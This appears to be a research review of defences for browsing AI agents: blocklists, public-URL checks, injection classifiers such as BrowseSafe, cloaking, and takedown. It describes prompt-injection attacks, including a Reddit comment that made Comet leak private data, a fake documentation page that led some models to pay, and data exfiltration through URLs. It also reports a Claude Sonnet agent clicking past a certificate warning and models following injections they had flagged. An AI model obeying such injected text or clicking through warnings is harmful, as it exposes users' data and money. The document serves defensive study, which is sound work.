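Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, measured how many people phishing pages deceived before browsers began to warn about them. They worked with a large financial company that phishers often imitated. Many of the fake pages loaded images or other files from the company's real site, so the company's logs recorded visits to those pages. Over a year, the researchers matched this traffic to 404,628 phishing addresses and looked for fraud on the visitors' accounts.

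On average, 21 hours passed between the first victim's visit and the last. Security organisations detected the attack almost nine hours after the first visit, and by then about 63 percent of the victims had opened the page. Browser warnings worked well once they appeared. In browsers that had them, the attacks' success rate fell to 72 percent of its earlier level within an hour of detection and 44 percent after two hours, and it was below 10 percent from the seventh hour on.

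The attacks behind these averages varied widely. The largest tenth accounted for 89 percent of the victims, and some campaigns stayed online for up to nine months by evading detection.

The nine-hour delay includes the time it took anyone to find the page. In *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) measured how fast blocklist operators respond to reports by building 2,862 harmless imitations of phishing sites and reporting them. The operators listed simple sites after as little as 55 minutes on average. Common evasion methods, such as redirecting visitors through a link-shortening service, raised the average to as much as 2 hours and 58 minutes and made a site up to 19 percent less likely to be listed. Some sites that used more sophisticated scripts never appeared on a list.

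Most unsafe sites could last less than 10 minutes, as Google stated, even if the average phishing attack lasted 21 hours, because a few long attacks can raise an average considerably. Google's statement also came about five years after the phishing data and covered other kinds of unsafe site.

A correct listing does not protect a visitor who ignores the warning. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) analyzed data on more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. People continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They heeded most warnings, contrary to a common belief at the time, but the figures are old and both browsers have since changed.

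Google says Safe Browsing helps protect more than five billion devices. That figure doesn't measure the share of dangerous pages the service catches.

### Many agents did not check

Most browsing agents use a version of an ordinary browser. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents also have the browser's blocklist. They asked eight agents to visit and summarize a harmless page that Google keeps on its list for testing.

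Six of the eight agents showed no warning: ChatGPT Agent, Comet, Amazon's Nova Act, Browserbase's Director, Browser Use and Google's Project Mariner. Claude Computer Use and Claude for Chrome did show one, which came from the browsers they controlled, Firefox and Chrome.

The researchers reported the problem to the companies in October 2025. Perplexity had fixed Comet by 2 December. OpenAI and Browserbase dismissed the reports, Amazon and Google were investigating, and Browser Use had not replied. Two of the four researchers work at Brave, which competes with some of these products, but anyone can repeat the test because the page is public.

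Testing an agent on one page can show whether it displays the warning, but not how many real phishing pages it would open. The security company LayerX tried to measure that in 2025 with the 100 phishing pages most recently reported to public collections such as PhishTank. In October it ran the same kind of test on Atlas, OpenAI's new browser, with 103 malicious pages.

| Browser | Malicious pages stopped |
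|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge | 54% |
| Google Chrome | 47% |
| Dia | 46% |
| Comet | 7% |
| Genspark | 7% |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 5.8% |

Dia, an AI browser, gave the same result as Chrome for 97 percent of the pages, so it almost certainly used Google's list. Comet and Genspark blocked no pages for being on a list of dangerous addresses, though they stopped a few because of faulty security certificates, the files that let a browser verify a site's identity. All three AI browsers were built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, so building on Chromium evidently doesn't guarantee Chrome's protection. Companies can get Google's list through a service called Web Risk.

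LayerX benefits when browsers look weak, because it sells a browser add-on, which it says identified such pages with 98 percent accuracy. LayerX wrote in its post about Atlas that Atlas users were nearly 90 percent more vulnerable to phishing than users of other browsers. By its own figures, Atlas let through about 1.8 times as many pages as Chrome and twice as many as Edge. The results also depend heavily on how new the pages were, since a list that misses a page may include it an hour later. But Ukani and colleagues got a similar result for Comet with a different method, and timing does not easily explain Comet's lack of any list-based block.

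These tests show how the products worked in autumn 2025, and some of the products have since changed a great deal. OpenAI announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026 and that its browsing features would move into ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent. The release notes in *ChatGPT Atlas*, which run to March 2026, mention no new protection against phishing.

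A model that could recognise dangerous addresses by itself would have less need of a list. But *MalURLBench* (2026), which tests this ability, starts from evidence that attackers can make a model trust a malicious address by changing its structure. A hash lookup isn't open to this kind of manipulation, because it only checks whether the address matches an entry.

Some agent frameworks let developers write their own lists of permitted and forbidden sites. The 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* found that developers mostly maintain such controls by hand and that coverage is incomplete. The software that enforces a list can also have bugs. Ukani and colleagues cite earlier research that found a flaw in Browser Use's feature for restricting which sites an agent can visit.

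### What a list of poisoned pages would involve

Every test so far used phishing or other malicious pages aimed at people. An agent that passed them all could still open a page whose only harmful content is a hidden instruction to AI systems, because such a page is not one of Google's three types.

In some ways, poisoned pages would be easier to list than phishing pages. Many stay up for months, so a delay of a few hours in listing them, which is so harmful with phishing, would make little difference. With one entry per host, 285 entries could cover every poisoned page in the main count by Khodayari and colleagues. The format could probably hold such entries too, since Google's server already returns the type of threat with each hash.

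However, listing whole hosts would block many harmless pages. Some of the 285 hosts are platforms where outsiders post job advertisements or products for sale, and a user who sends an agent to look for jobs would not want it to avoid an entire jobs site because of tricks by a few applicants or employers.

Comments are even harder to block by address. Brave's demonstration against Comet used a Reddit comment. Blocking all of Reddit would deprive agents of millions of useful discussions, and blocking only that thread's address would still deprive them of every other comment in it. The comment might also appear at a second address, such as its author's profile page. If a moderator deleted the comment, the thread would be safe again, but agents would keep avoiding it until someone reviewed the list entry.

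Blocklist operators already have a version of this problem with phishing pages on hacked sites. Oest and colleagues point out in *PhishTime* that operators must avoid blocking the site's legitimate content, and that some phishing software creates many folders on one site, each of which needs its own entry. But a phishing page has its own address, while a comment shares one with the article and everyone else's replies.

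### Which injections count as dangerous

Someone would also have to decide which injections justify listing a site. A list of every site with a known injection would consist mostly of sites whose operators want to disrupt scrapers or protect their content, and some of those operators might be glad to lose AI visitors. Other operators only want assistants to mention their name, and a small shop could lose customers if it were listed for a line of promotional text that most models ignore.

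A narrow list, covering only pages with injections meant to delete or steal data, would be easy to justify. It would also be short, since only about 1 percent of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected had those aims. But the attackers behind such injections also have the most reason to hide them from whoever compiles the list.

A sensible test might be whether the user would be worse off if the agent obeyed the page's instructions. Theft clearly meets this test. So does the fake documentation page that Zscaler reported, which Google could probably already list as social engineering because it tried to defraud people as well as agents. Other cases are disputable, such as an employer's hidden request for AI systems to identify themselves. Phishing lists rarely face this difficulty, since few people would dispute that a fake bank site belongs on one.

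### Warnings without a person to read them

Safe Browsing was designed for a person who can stop and reconsider. An agent may treat a warning as an obstacle to finishing its task. Ukani and colleagues placed a page about shoes on a site with an untrustworthy certificate. Browser Use's browser displayed a warning, and the model, a version of Claude Sonnet, clicked through it to find the price. This was a certificate warning, but the model might treat a Safe Browsing warning the same way.

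Other agents did better in the same test. Claude for Chrome, Comet and Nova Act refused to visit the page, while Claude Computer Use and Project Mariner asked the user what to do.

A harness can refuse to load a listed page, whatever the model decides. In this respect, a blocklist could protect agents better than it protects people, a quarter of whom continued past Chrome's warnings in 2013. But if a harmless page were listed by mistake, the agent could not load it at all, and nobody would be there to notice the error.

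Letting the user decide would avoid that, and Google lists extra confirmation as one possible response to a match. But most known injections are invisible to people, so the user might open the page, see an ordinary article and tell the agent to go ahead. The warning would need to explain that the danger is to the agent, and preferably show the injected text.

### Opening only addresses already seen in public

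A company could list the sites an agent is allowed to open instead of listing every dangerous address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), by Spânu and Shadwell, gives two reasons why this falls short. Many respectable sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, so an agent might start on a trusted site and finish on an attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings about harmless sites, because people use far more of the web than its best-known parts, and users who see many false alarms learn to click through them.

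OpenAI chose a narrower rule that applies to exact addresses and deals only with the danger that an address can carry private data to a site. Sites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, so an attacker who gets an agent to open an address containing private data can read the data in the log. The user may notice nothing if the agent was only loading an image.

Suppose a user has told an assistant that their cat is called Biscuit. A page then leads the assistant to load a picture from photos.example/cat.png?name=Biscuit. The picture is ordinary, but the owner of photos.example now knows the cat's name.

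Under OpenAI's rule, ChatGPT first looks for the exact address in an index of the public web. A crawler builds this index by following public links, much as a search engine does, and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. It may well have found photos.example/cat.png, but it has no record of the version ending in "Biscuit", which nobody had published, so ChatGPT doesn't load that version automatically. Instead, it tells the agent to try another site, or warns the user that the link is unverified and might contain information from the conversation. ChatGPT could load the plain address, because doing so reveals only that someone asked for a picture of a cat.

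The crawler has to collect addresses independently of users' browsing, because otherwise an address containing a private detail could enter the index and later be treated as public.

Chrome has a similar rule for its built-in agent. Parker (2025) writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that a fixed check restricts addresses generated by the model to "known, public URLs". Chrome also keeps a list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information, and the agent must ask the user before going to one. Safe Browsing still looks for traditional scams, but a separate system checks each page for injections, so Google evidently doesn't rely on its existing blocklist to find them.

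OpenAI says its check doesn't verify what a page contains. If a public page states that a museum opens at midnight, the address passes the check and the agent may repeat the mistake. An injection on the same page would also reach the model. The poisoned pages in the largest count all came from a public crawl, so an index of similar breadth would probably include many of them. A blocklist would also let through any that nobody has reported.

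The rule also does not cover other ways of sending information out. In Brave's demonstration, Comet leaked the private details in the text of a Reddit reply, so checking the address would not have found them.

The rule can also produce false alarms. A page published a minute ago may be missing from the index, and a customer's order page or a document shared by private link should never be in it. OpenAI limits the disruption by applying the check only when the agent is about to fetch something automatically, and by letting the user open an unverified link after a warning. The user then has to judge whether a long, unfamiliar address contains anything private.

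## Scanning pages for hidden instructions

Checking an address against a list does not reveal what an unlisted page contains, but a scanner examines the page itself. Google used scanners to find pages with drive-by downloads and add them to Safe Browsing, and both Google and Perplexity have built scanners that look for injections as an agent reads. Injections are harder to find in one respect, because they are only text and finding them requires judging what the text is for. A page that exploits a browser, by contrast, changes something on the computer, which a scanner can detect.

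### A changed computer as proof

In 2005, a team at Microsoft built a scanner that detected drive-by downloads by opening web pages and letting any attack run. *Automated Web Patrol with Strider HoneyMonkeys* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2006) describes "monkey programs" that operated Internet Explorer inside virtual machines. Each program opened a page and waited about two minutes without clicking anything. Browsers normally save files only in their own folders, and the program had not agreed to install anything. If a program file or registry entry appeared anywhere else, the page had therefore exploited a flaw. The system then destroyed the virtual machine and started a clean one.

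This test worked even for exploits that nobody had seen before. In July 2005, within two and a half hours of scanning, it found a page that exploited a flaw Microsoft had not yet fixed. But one computer could check only 3,000 to 4,000 pages a day, even though each virtual machine opened several pages at once and rechecked them one by one only if something changed. This is why Google's 2008 study used a fast filter to choose which pages to open.

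Another kind of scanner imitates a browser instead of running a real one. Marco Cova and colleagues built one called JSAND, which runs a page's scripts and looks for signs of malicious behaviour. Such a scanner can identify which flaw a page attacks, but misses attacks on flaws its makers don't know about (Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, *Trends in Circumventing Web-Malware Detection*, 2011). Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues used a related scanner, Wepawet, to confirm that 33,195 URLs on 6,541 sites were sending visitors to Mebroot's servers.

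By 2011, Google was combining a virtual machine, an imitation browser, antivirus programs and records of which domains had served malware. Rajab and colleagues found that none of these was effective alone. Combining detectors also prevented errors in autumn 2008, when a faulty setting made the system treat a harmless process as malicious. The other detectors found nothing wrong with the pages, so Google did not misclassify any.

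Google's team reported fewer than a handful of false-alarm incidents in four years. The researchers acknowledged that false alarms are hard to count in a working system, and one incident could have affected many sites. But browsers were showing about 3 million malware warnings a day, according to Google's *Four Years of Web Malware* (2011), so website owners would probably have noticed frequent errors.

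### How attackers hid from scanners

Attackers couldn't easily exploit a computer without changing it, but they could avoid attacking the scanner's computer. Wang, Beck and colleagues expected them to identify it by recognising its internet address, testing whether a person was present or detecting the virtual machine.

The 2011 study covered about 1.6 billion pages that Google had collected since December 2006. To separate changes on the web from improvements in its own detectors, the team rechecked a sample of 160 million pages with a single version of the system. The team concluded that attacks were becoming more complex and evasive. Some pages tested for small differences between Internet Explorer and an imitation of it. Others waited for the visitor to agree to install something, which is hard for an automated scanner to simulate.

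The simplest and arguably the most effective method was cloaking by internet address, using a list of scanners' addresses. Google responded by studying traffic to suspicious domains from addresses outside the company. It also ran its scanners in ways that would "mimic regular user traffic", according to two members of its security team in Dark Reading's *Google Report*.

Within a few years, cloaking software was for sale. For *Cloak of Visibility*, Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues (2016) obtained ten cloaking packages that criminals were discussing on underground forums, priced from $167 to $13,188. One list of visitors to avoid covered more than 50 million internet addresses, including those of 30 security companies and several universities. Another service charged $350 a year for a list of 54,166 addresses, mostly belonging to search engines, and updated it twice a day.

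The team then opened 135,577 search results and advertisements for products that scammers favour, such as luxury goods and weight-loss supplements. They used 11 browser set-ups on home, mobile and data-centre connections and compared what each received. For these terms, 11.7 percent of the top 100 search results and 4.9 percent of the advertisements hid their real content from Google's crawler. The rates for ordinary searches are presumably lower.

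Many sites adapt their pages to phones or to the visitor's country, so a difference between two copies of a page does not prove cloaking. The team's detector had to tell these harmless differences from deceptive ones. On pages already known to be cloaked or harmless, it was right 95.5 percent of the time and wrongly flagged 0.9 percent of the harmless pages.

### Classifiers for injected text

According to Parker, Chrome checks pages for its built-in agent with a classifier, a program that sorts its input into categories. The classifier runs alongside the planning model, which chooses the agent's next action. If it finds content written to make the model work against the user's goal, Chrome prevents the agent from acting on that content. Parker acknowledges that the classifier "cannot flag everything", and Google combines it with other safeguards. The December 2025 announcement does not give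 the classifier's detection rate or false alarm rate.

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes Perplexity's detector, which divides a long page into pieces and checks them in parallel. If any piece looks malicious, the system withholds the whole page and gives the agent a notice explaining what happened, so that the agent doesn't try again. The notice leaves out the suspicious text, because the agent might obey it while explaining the danger to the user. The paper also proposes sending borderline cases to a slower, more capable model.

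To train and test the detector, the team made 14,719 pages using anonymised text from real websites. About half of the test pages contained an invented injection. The team also added harmless material that resembles a hidden attack and is common on real websites, such as invisible text for screen readers and hidden form fields containing security codes. These look-alikes reduced average accuracy across more than 20 models from about 90 percent on pages with none to about 81 percent on pages with three.

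BrowseSafe caught 84.1 percent of the poisoned test pages, with 97.8 percent precision. The researchers had aimed for a false alarm rate of 1 percent, but their published scores imply a rate of about 1.7 percent on the test pages. The detector worked well on unfamiliar websites but much worse when an injection was in a part of the page where no training example had contained one.

These scores are for the detector, not for Comet, Perplexity's browser. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, found no published safety evaluation of Comet.

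### No equivalent of the changed computer

The BrowseSafe team knew which test pages were poisoned because it had written the injections. A scanner on the open web has no such labels, and no new file to reveal an attack. The same sentence can be an attack on one page and a quotation on another, as Google found with articles about injection. Pages also contain many legitimate instructions, such as help text and button labels, that aren't meant to interfere with anyone's task.

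The nearest thing to a HoneyMonkey test is to give the page to an agent and watch what it does. Zscaler did this with its fake documentation page, and the payment was as easy to see as a new file. But only 4 of the 26 models paid, so a test with one of the other 22 would have made the page look safe. An agent can also do something strange by mistake on a harmless page.

The more recent *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much judgement it takes to confirm injections. The team started with about 603,000 pages that a classifier had flagged among those a working browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. It then added a sample of pages that matched typical phrases, which brought the total to 1,092,957 after duplicates were removed. Three AI models judged each page twice, and the team accepted a page as poisoned if at least four of the six votes agreed.

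Only 58,036 pages, or 5.3 percent, passed. The total includes pages found by phrase, so this percentage is not the classifier's precision. But even if the classifier had flagged every confirmed page, only about one in ten of its flags would have been correct, judging by the models' votes. Those votes are also opinions, whereas HoneyMonkeys could establish that a page had installed a program without relying on a vote.

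### Detection scores in 2026

The same team used the confirmed pages, along with some older invented attacks, to make 38,675 pairs of pages, each containing a page with an injection and a clean copy of it. The pairing prevents a detector from succeeding just by learning which topics or layouts attackers prefer. They trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on some of the pairs, tested it on the rest, and compared it with general-purpose models that were given only written instructions for the task.

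The table gives results for pages in HTML and false alarm rates for the accessibility tree. The F1 score combines precision with the share of attacks caught, and a perfect detector scores 100.

| Detector | F1, HTML | False alarm rate, HTML | False alarm rate, accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 | 14.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 | 21.0% | 19.1% |
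| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.2 | 25.3% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 66.9% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 1.4% | 4.7% |

Some of the best general-purpose models raised false alarms on a seventh to a quarter of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 raised far fewer but missed about a fifth of the attacks. Llama had a low false alarm rate only because it flagged hardly anything. BrowseSafe-Guard did best and cost about $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading commercial models. A second version for screenshots had a false alarm rate of 6.1 percent.

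These scores probably overstate how well all the detectors work. A real injection entered the collection only if the original classifier or a list of phrases flagged it and the judging models then agreed, so the test leaves out attacks that all of them missed. BrowseSafe-Guard had a further advantage because it was trained on pages from the same collection.

The researchers also had 15 of the models carry out ordinary tasks on the poisoned pages. The models followed the injection at least partly in 11,035 cases, and in 74 percent of these, the same model had identified the page as an attack when asked only to classify it. GPT-6 Astra both flagged and followed the injection on 1.6 percent of pages, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 19.7 percent. An agent that can recognise an injection may still follow it during a task, which is a good reason to run the detector separately.

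### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

A detector's precision depends on the share of pages it scans that are harmful. BrowseSafe's 97.8 percent precision comes from a test in which about half the pages were poisoned. The share is much smaller on the web.

Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of harmful pages and flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. The table applies these invented rates to three groups of pages. The first two groups use the numbers of drive-by pages that Wang, Beck and colleagues found in 2005, one among pages they already suspected and the other among a search engine's most popular results. The third uses the rough estimate of 8 poisoned pages per million random pages.

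| Pages scanned | Harmful pages | Harmful pages flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,190 suspicious pages | 207 | 186 | 16 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 popular pages | 710 | 639 | 999 | 39% |
| 1,000,000 random pages | 8 | 7 | 1,000 | 0.7% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but in the last, more than 99 percent of its alarms are false. Someone who checked the alarms by hand would read about 140 harmless pages for each poisoned one.

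The hypothetical false alarm rate is also lower than the published ones. At its strictest reported setting, BrowseSafe-Guard flagged 0.83 percent of clean HTML pages, or about 8,300 false alarms per million clean pages. It might do better on ordinary pages, because the clean copies in the test came from pages that had already attracted suspicion and may contain unusually many instructions.

The number of poisoned pages that agents encounter is uncertain. At 8 per million, an agent would have to read about 7 billion pages to encounter the 58,036 that Chen and colleagues confirmed. They do not report how many pages the agent read, and their collection includes emails and shared documents as well as public pages. If 800 of every million pages an agent read were poisoned, a hundred times the random estimate, the detector in the example would have a precision of about 42 percent.

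### Blocking the page or only the action

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the harness does next. If it withholds the page, the agent may be unable to finish a safe task. Chen and colleagues measured this effect by placing BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent that used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector flagged 6.9 percent of clean pages, and the agent's task completion rate on clean pages fell from 97.9 to 91.2 percent.

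The benefit against the injections in the collection was smaller. They succeeded in 4 percent of tasks without the detector and 1.4 percent with it. The detector prevented fewer than 3 attacks per hundred tasks on poisoned pages, but it reduced the number of completed tasks by almost 7 per hundred on clean pages, which are much more common. It may still be worthwhile, because a stolen password is worse than an unfinished task. But when the model already resists most crude injections, blocking every flagged page can stop more legitimate tasks than attacks.

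Published tests also show that attackers who keep revising their text can get past detectors much more often than these figures suggest. *Building Browser Agents* argues that detection usually makes attacks less likely without eliminating any type of attack, and that even a small failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or bank accounts.

Stopping only risky actions makes false alarms less disruptive. Suppose again that an agent attempts a risky action, such as a purchase or a message, on one page in a hundred. If the 1,000 false alarms in the earlier example were spread evenly across pages, only about 10 would interrupt the user's task. The rest would fall on pages the agent was only reading. The false alarms may not be spread evenly, though, because a checkout page has more instructions than a news article.

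Chrome's classifier works roughly this way, because it stops actions based on the suspicious content. It can run while the model is still planning, as long as it finishes before the agent acts. An injection may still distort a summary, but that may be an acceptable compromise, since most known injections would do little more than spoil the agent's answer, and the most serious harm usually requires an action.

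However, a harness must recognise which actions are risky. Posting a reply on Reddit is ordinary for an agent, and in Brave's demonstration it was dangerous only because of what the reply contained.

### Pages that only an agent sees

Sites can use cloaking against agents too, as the documentation site in *A Whole New World* demonstrated in 2025. Older cloaking hid an attack from scanners but showed it to the people it targeted. When the target is an agent, a site can also hide the attack from the user, so someone who opens the page to find out why the agent misbehaved may see nothing unusual.

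The demonstration shows that this is possible, not that it is common, and counts based on Common Crawl can't settle the question.

Some agents identify themselves to the sites they visit. Sites can use this information to apply their rules for automated visitors, but malicious sites can also use it to choose which visitors to attack. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Perplexity publishes the names that two of its programs send to websites, but Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Staying anonymous is not a reliable defence, because a site may recognise an agent in other ways.

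A central crawler is unlikely to find such pages unless it can pass for one of the targeted agents. Invernizzi and colleagues recognised the same weakness in older scanners and argued for comparing the pages that real users receive, so that a site could no longer avoid detection by showing crawlers a harmless version. *Cloaker Catcher* (Duan, Wang and Lee, 2017) also describes a system that detects cloaking from the visitor's side.

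A scanner that works alongside an agent, as Chrome's and BrowseSafe's do, checks the page the agent actually received. It doesn't need to compare that page with other copies, so it doesn't matter if the site sends crawlers a harmless one. It can also check pages behind a login, which a public crawler never sees. But it has to work quickly. In the BrowseSafe tests, the detector took less than a second for a typical page, while one of the more accurate general-purpose models took more than 20 seconds.

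A central scanner can work slowly, using expensive models and human reviewers, and then share each finding with every user. This suits injections that stay on public pages for months. Scanners on users' devices can help other users only if they report what they find, which raises the privacy problem that Invernizzi and colleagues foresaw, because the pages an agent reads may include its user's email and orders. To publish the pages in BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues had to mask personal information and replace real names, contact details and web addresses, leaving only the injections unchanged.

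## Takedown, clean-up notices and platform rules

A scanner protects only the agents that use it, and the poisoned page stays online for the rest. Takedown, which means removing harmful content or its address, would protect every agent. Against older web threats, takedown depended on finding someone with both the power and a reason to remove the page. That is harder with most known injections, because the site's own operator put them there.

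### Four remedies

Defenders can act against the source of a harmful page in four ways.

| Remedy | Who can apply it | What the attacker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a malicious server | The hosting company or its internet provider | A rented machine, which may cost less than a dollar to replace |
| Tell the owner of a hacked site | Anyone who finds the problem, though the owner has to fix it | Access to the site, until the next break-in |
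| Remove a post or advertisement | The platform or advertising company | The post and perhaps an account |
| Demote a page in search | The search engine | Visitors from that search engine, but not the page itself |

A registrar, the company through which someone registers a domain name, can also suspend the name and leave the server running.

### Removing the server

Drive-by downloads usually delivered the exploit from a separate server. *Driving in the Cloud* (Nappa, Rafique and Caballero, 2013) tracked 488 of these servers for 11 months from March 2012, checking each about once an hour. The median server lasted 16 hours, but a tenth lasted more than a week, and some up to two and a half months.

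In September 2012 the team began reporting servers that it had been tracking for a day. It sent 19 reports, each with a recording of network traffic in which the server attacked a test computer. An abuse report normally goes to the internet provider responsible for the server's address, which forwards it to the hosting company if that is a separate business. Twelve of the 19 reports (63 percent) got no reply, though the paper gives 61 percent. After being reported, the servers stayed up for another 4.3 days on average, or 3.0 days when the provider replied and 5.1 days when it didn't.

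One provider disconnected the server immediately. Another forwarded the report to its customer and acted only after the researchers wrote again. A third told the researchers to contact the customer themselves and wait five days. That customer then refused to act unless the researchers gave their real names, which they had withheld because an abuse report can reach the criminals.

Nineteen reports are too few to say much about providers in general. The team also had no matching group of unreported servers, so they couldn't tell how much difference the reports made. The study's evidence on cost is stronger. Attackers rented at least 60 percent of the servers from cloud hosting companies, some of which bill by the day. Groups with several servers replaced those that went offline with copies, and some groups operated for months. Nappa and colleagues recommended more effort to prosecute the people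 behind these operations, as Russian police later did with Blackhole's author.

Some poisoned pages, such as the fake documentation page that Zscaler reported, are on sites that the attackers own. A hosting company could remove these in the same way. The attackers would probably lose more than if they lost an exploit server, because a copy at a new address would have to regain its search ranking. But the abuse report would be harder to write, because a recording of one agent obeying the page is weaker evidence than a recording of an exploit.

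### What a delay costs

For *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2007) checked 1,695 ordinary phishing sites twice an hour. The median site stayed up for about 20 hours, but a few lasted for weeks and raised the average to 62 hours.

Visitor records suggested that a site deceived about 18 people if it came down within a day of the first report, and 8 more for each additional day it stayed up. The estimate is rough because only 20 sites had usable daily figures, and the researchers assumed that half of the completed forms were genuine, the proportion in a sample of 414.

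The most organised phishers, known as the rock-phish gang, kept a pool of domain names and hacked machines. When a provider disconnected one machine, the gang's sites switched to another, and the gang soon added a replacement. The gang's domains lasted 95 hours on average, and 196 hours under a newer system that used hundreds of machines a week. Moore and Clayton concluded that takedown reduced the damage but was too slow to be the only defence.

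Some of the delay came from poor communication. A year later, the same researchers found that phishing sites stayed up about five days longer when the companies hired to remove them didn't know they existed, according to CircleID (2008).

Fast removal matters less for the many poisoned pages that stay up for months, and sharing information may be a bigger obstacle to removing them. Khodayari and colleagues gave the injections they found to the providers of the models they tested, two makers of security filters and the design company Canva. They left the pages' addresses out of the public data to avoid singling out site owners, though other researchers can apply for the full data. Developers can use the public data to test a model, but a host or search engine can't remove a page without its address.

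### Telling the owner of a hacked site

The owner of a hacked site is a victim too, and taking the whole site down would add to the damage. In *Remedying Web Hijacking*, Li, Ho and colleagues (2016) studied how well warnings and notices worked instead, using 760,935 attacks on websites that Google detected between July 2014 and June 2015. Safe Browsing found sites with drive-by downloads, and Search Quality, a separate system, found sites hackers were using for scams or to manipulate search results.

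Owners could learn of an attack from the warnings Google showed visitors, or from an email to the domain's registered contact. Some also received a direct message through Search Console, Google's service for website owners.

| System and type of notice | Sites cleaned up | Time for half of the recovered sites to clean up |
|---|---|---|
| Search Quality: warning in search results | 43.4% | 18 days |
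| Search Quality: direct message as well | 76.8% | 7 days |
| Safe Browsing: browser and search warnings, with an email | 54.6% | 8 days |
| Safe Browsing: direct message as well | 82.4% | 3 days |

The Safe Browsing times cover only owners who asked Google to review their site.

This was not a controlled experiment, because Google gave some kind of warning in every case. Owners who sign up for Search Console may also be more attentive. But registered owners who received no message did only slightly better than unregistered ones. In the Search Quality cases, 24.5 percent of these registered owners had cleaned up after two weeks, compared with 21.0 percent of unregistered owners, so the message itself probably accounts for most of the improvement.

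Few site owners notice an attack without help. Li and colleagues cite a survey of more than 600 owners of hacked sites. Only 6 percent had discovered the attack through their own monitoring, while 49 percent had learned of it from a browser warning when they visited their own site. In another study they cite, researchers staged attacks on their own sites at 22 hosting companies, and only one company contacted them within 25 days.

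Owners also had trouble removing changes they couldn't see. Only 12 percent of sites recovered within 60 days when the hacker had added a redirect to another site, possibly because the redirect didn't work when the owner visited. By comparison, half of the sites were clean within 27 days when the attack was confined to one folder. More than 12 percent of sites suffered a new attack within 30 days, and many owners seem to have removed the symptoms without fixing the flaw that let the hacker in.

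Notices should also work when a hacker adds an injection to someone else's site, since the owner has good reason to remove it. Google's rules on hacked content already cover hidden text that intruders add to a page. But the notice would need to give the exact location, because most injections are invisible to an owner who opens the page. It would also have to persuade an owner who may never have heard of prompt injection. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* lists the obstacles to earlier security notices: they did not reach the owner, the owner distrusted them, or the owner thought the problem was unimportant.

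It is unclear how many sites this would help, because Khodayari and colleagues had no separate category for hacked sites. Some of the text they attributed to site operators may have been written by intruders.

### Removing posts, listings and advertisements

A platform can delete a poisoned comment and keep the rest of the discussion, which a blocklist cannot do. The attacker can usually post again from a new account, so removal has a lasting effect only if accounts are hard to get or take time to gain trust.

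The known cases are concentrated on a few sites. The operators of 25 hosts could in principle remove every injection that the main count found in job advertisements, marketplace listings and similar material. Injections in comments and other user posts appeared on 81 hosts. Copied wording is also easy to find, since 54 templates account for 95 percent of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected.

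Not every platform would want to remove them. Some forums changed their moderation after the Cornell paper, but a jobs site might welcome an employer's hidden test for automated applications. Text written for one discussion is also hard to recognise, as the Cornell team's fluent recommendations showed. In *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, Southern (2026) uses the Cornell work to explain why manipulation is difficult to stop at its source.

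### Google's rule on AI answers

On 15 May 2026, Google reworded its definition of search spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". These responses include AI Overviews (the summaries that appear with search results) and AI Mode (a more extensive form of AI search). PPC Land (2026) points out that the change applied existing rules to AI answers and didn't create new ones.

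Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google's automated systems look for violations, and an employee can also review a site and impose a penalty, which Google calls a manual action (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining manual actions*).

For a business that plants promotional text, losing its search ranking defeats the purpose. A penalty can also cover many pages at once. Khodayari and colleagues found one promotional text on 540 pages of a single site. Google says its automated systems can take months to recognise that a site has corrected the problem.

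But the rule fits only some injections. Google defines spam as deceiving users or manipulating its systems into "featuring content prominently". That definition fits promotional injections, about a tenth of the collection, much better than it fits text meant to drive AI systems away. The rule against hidden text applies to text placed solely to manipulate search engines, so it may not cover hidden instructions for a shopping agent. An attempt to steal data would fit better under Google's rule against malicious practices that compromise users' security or privacy.

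A penalty also leaves the page online. An agent that relies on Google may no longer find it, but one that uses another search engine or follows a link still can.

### Looking for enforcement

Google improved its automated spam detection in an update that ran from 24 to 26 June 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google Spam Update Rolls Out, AI Manipulation In Scope* (2026) connected the update with the new wording. But Google called it only "a normal spam update", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026). The timing alone doesn't show that the update dealt with AI manipulation.

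Later reports are suggestive but indirect. Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, described an August update that seemed to target mass-produced AI text. Schwartz (2026), in *Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?*, reported that in October some search specialists thought Google was issuing more manual actions, but their impression was about penalties in general.

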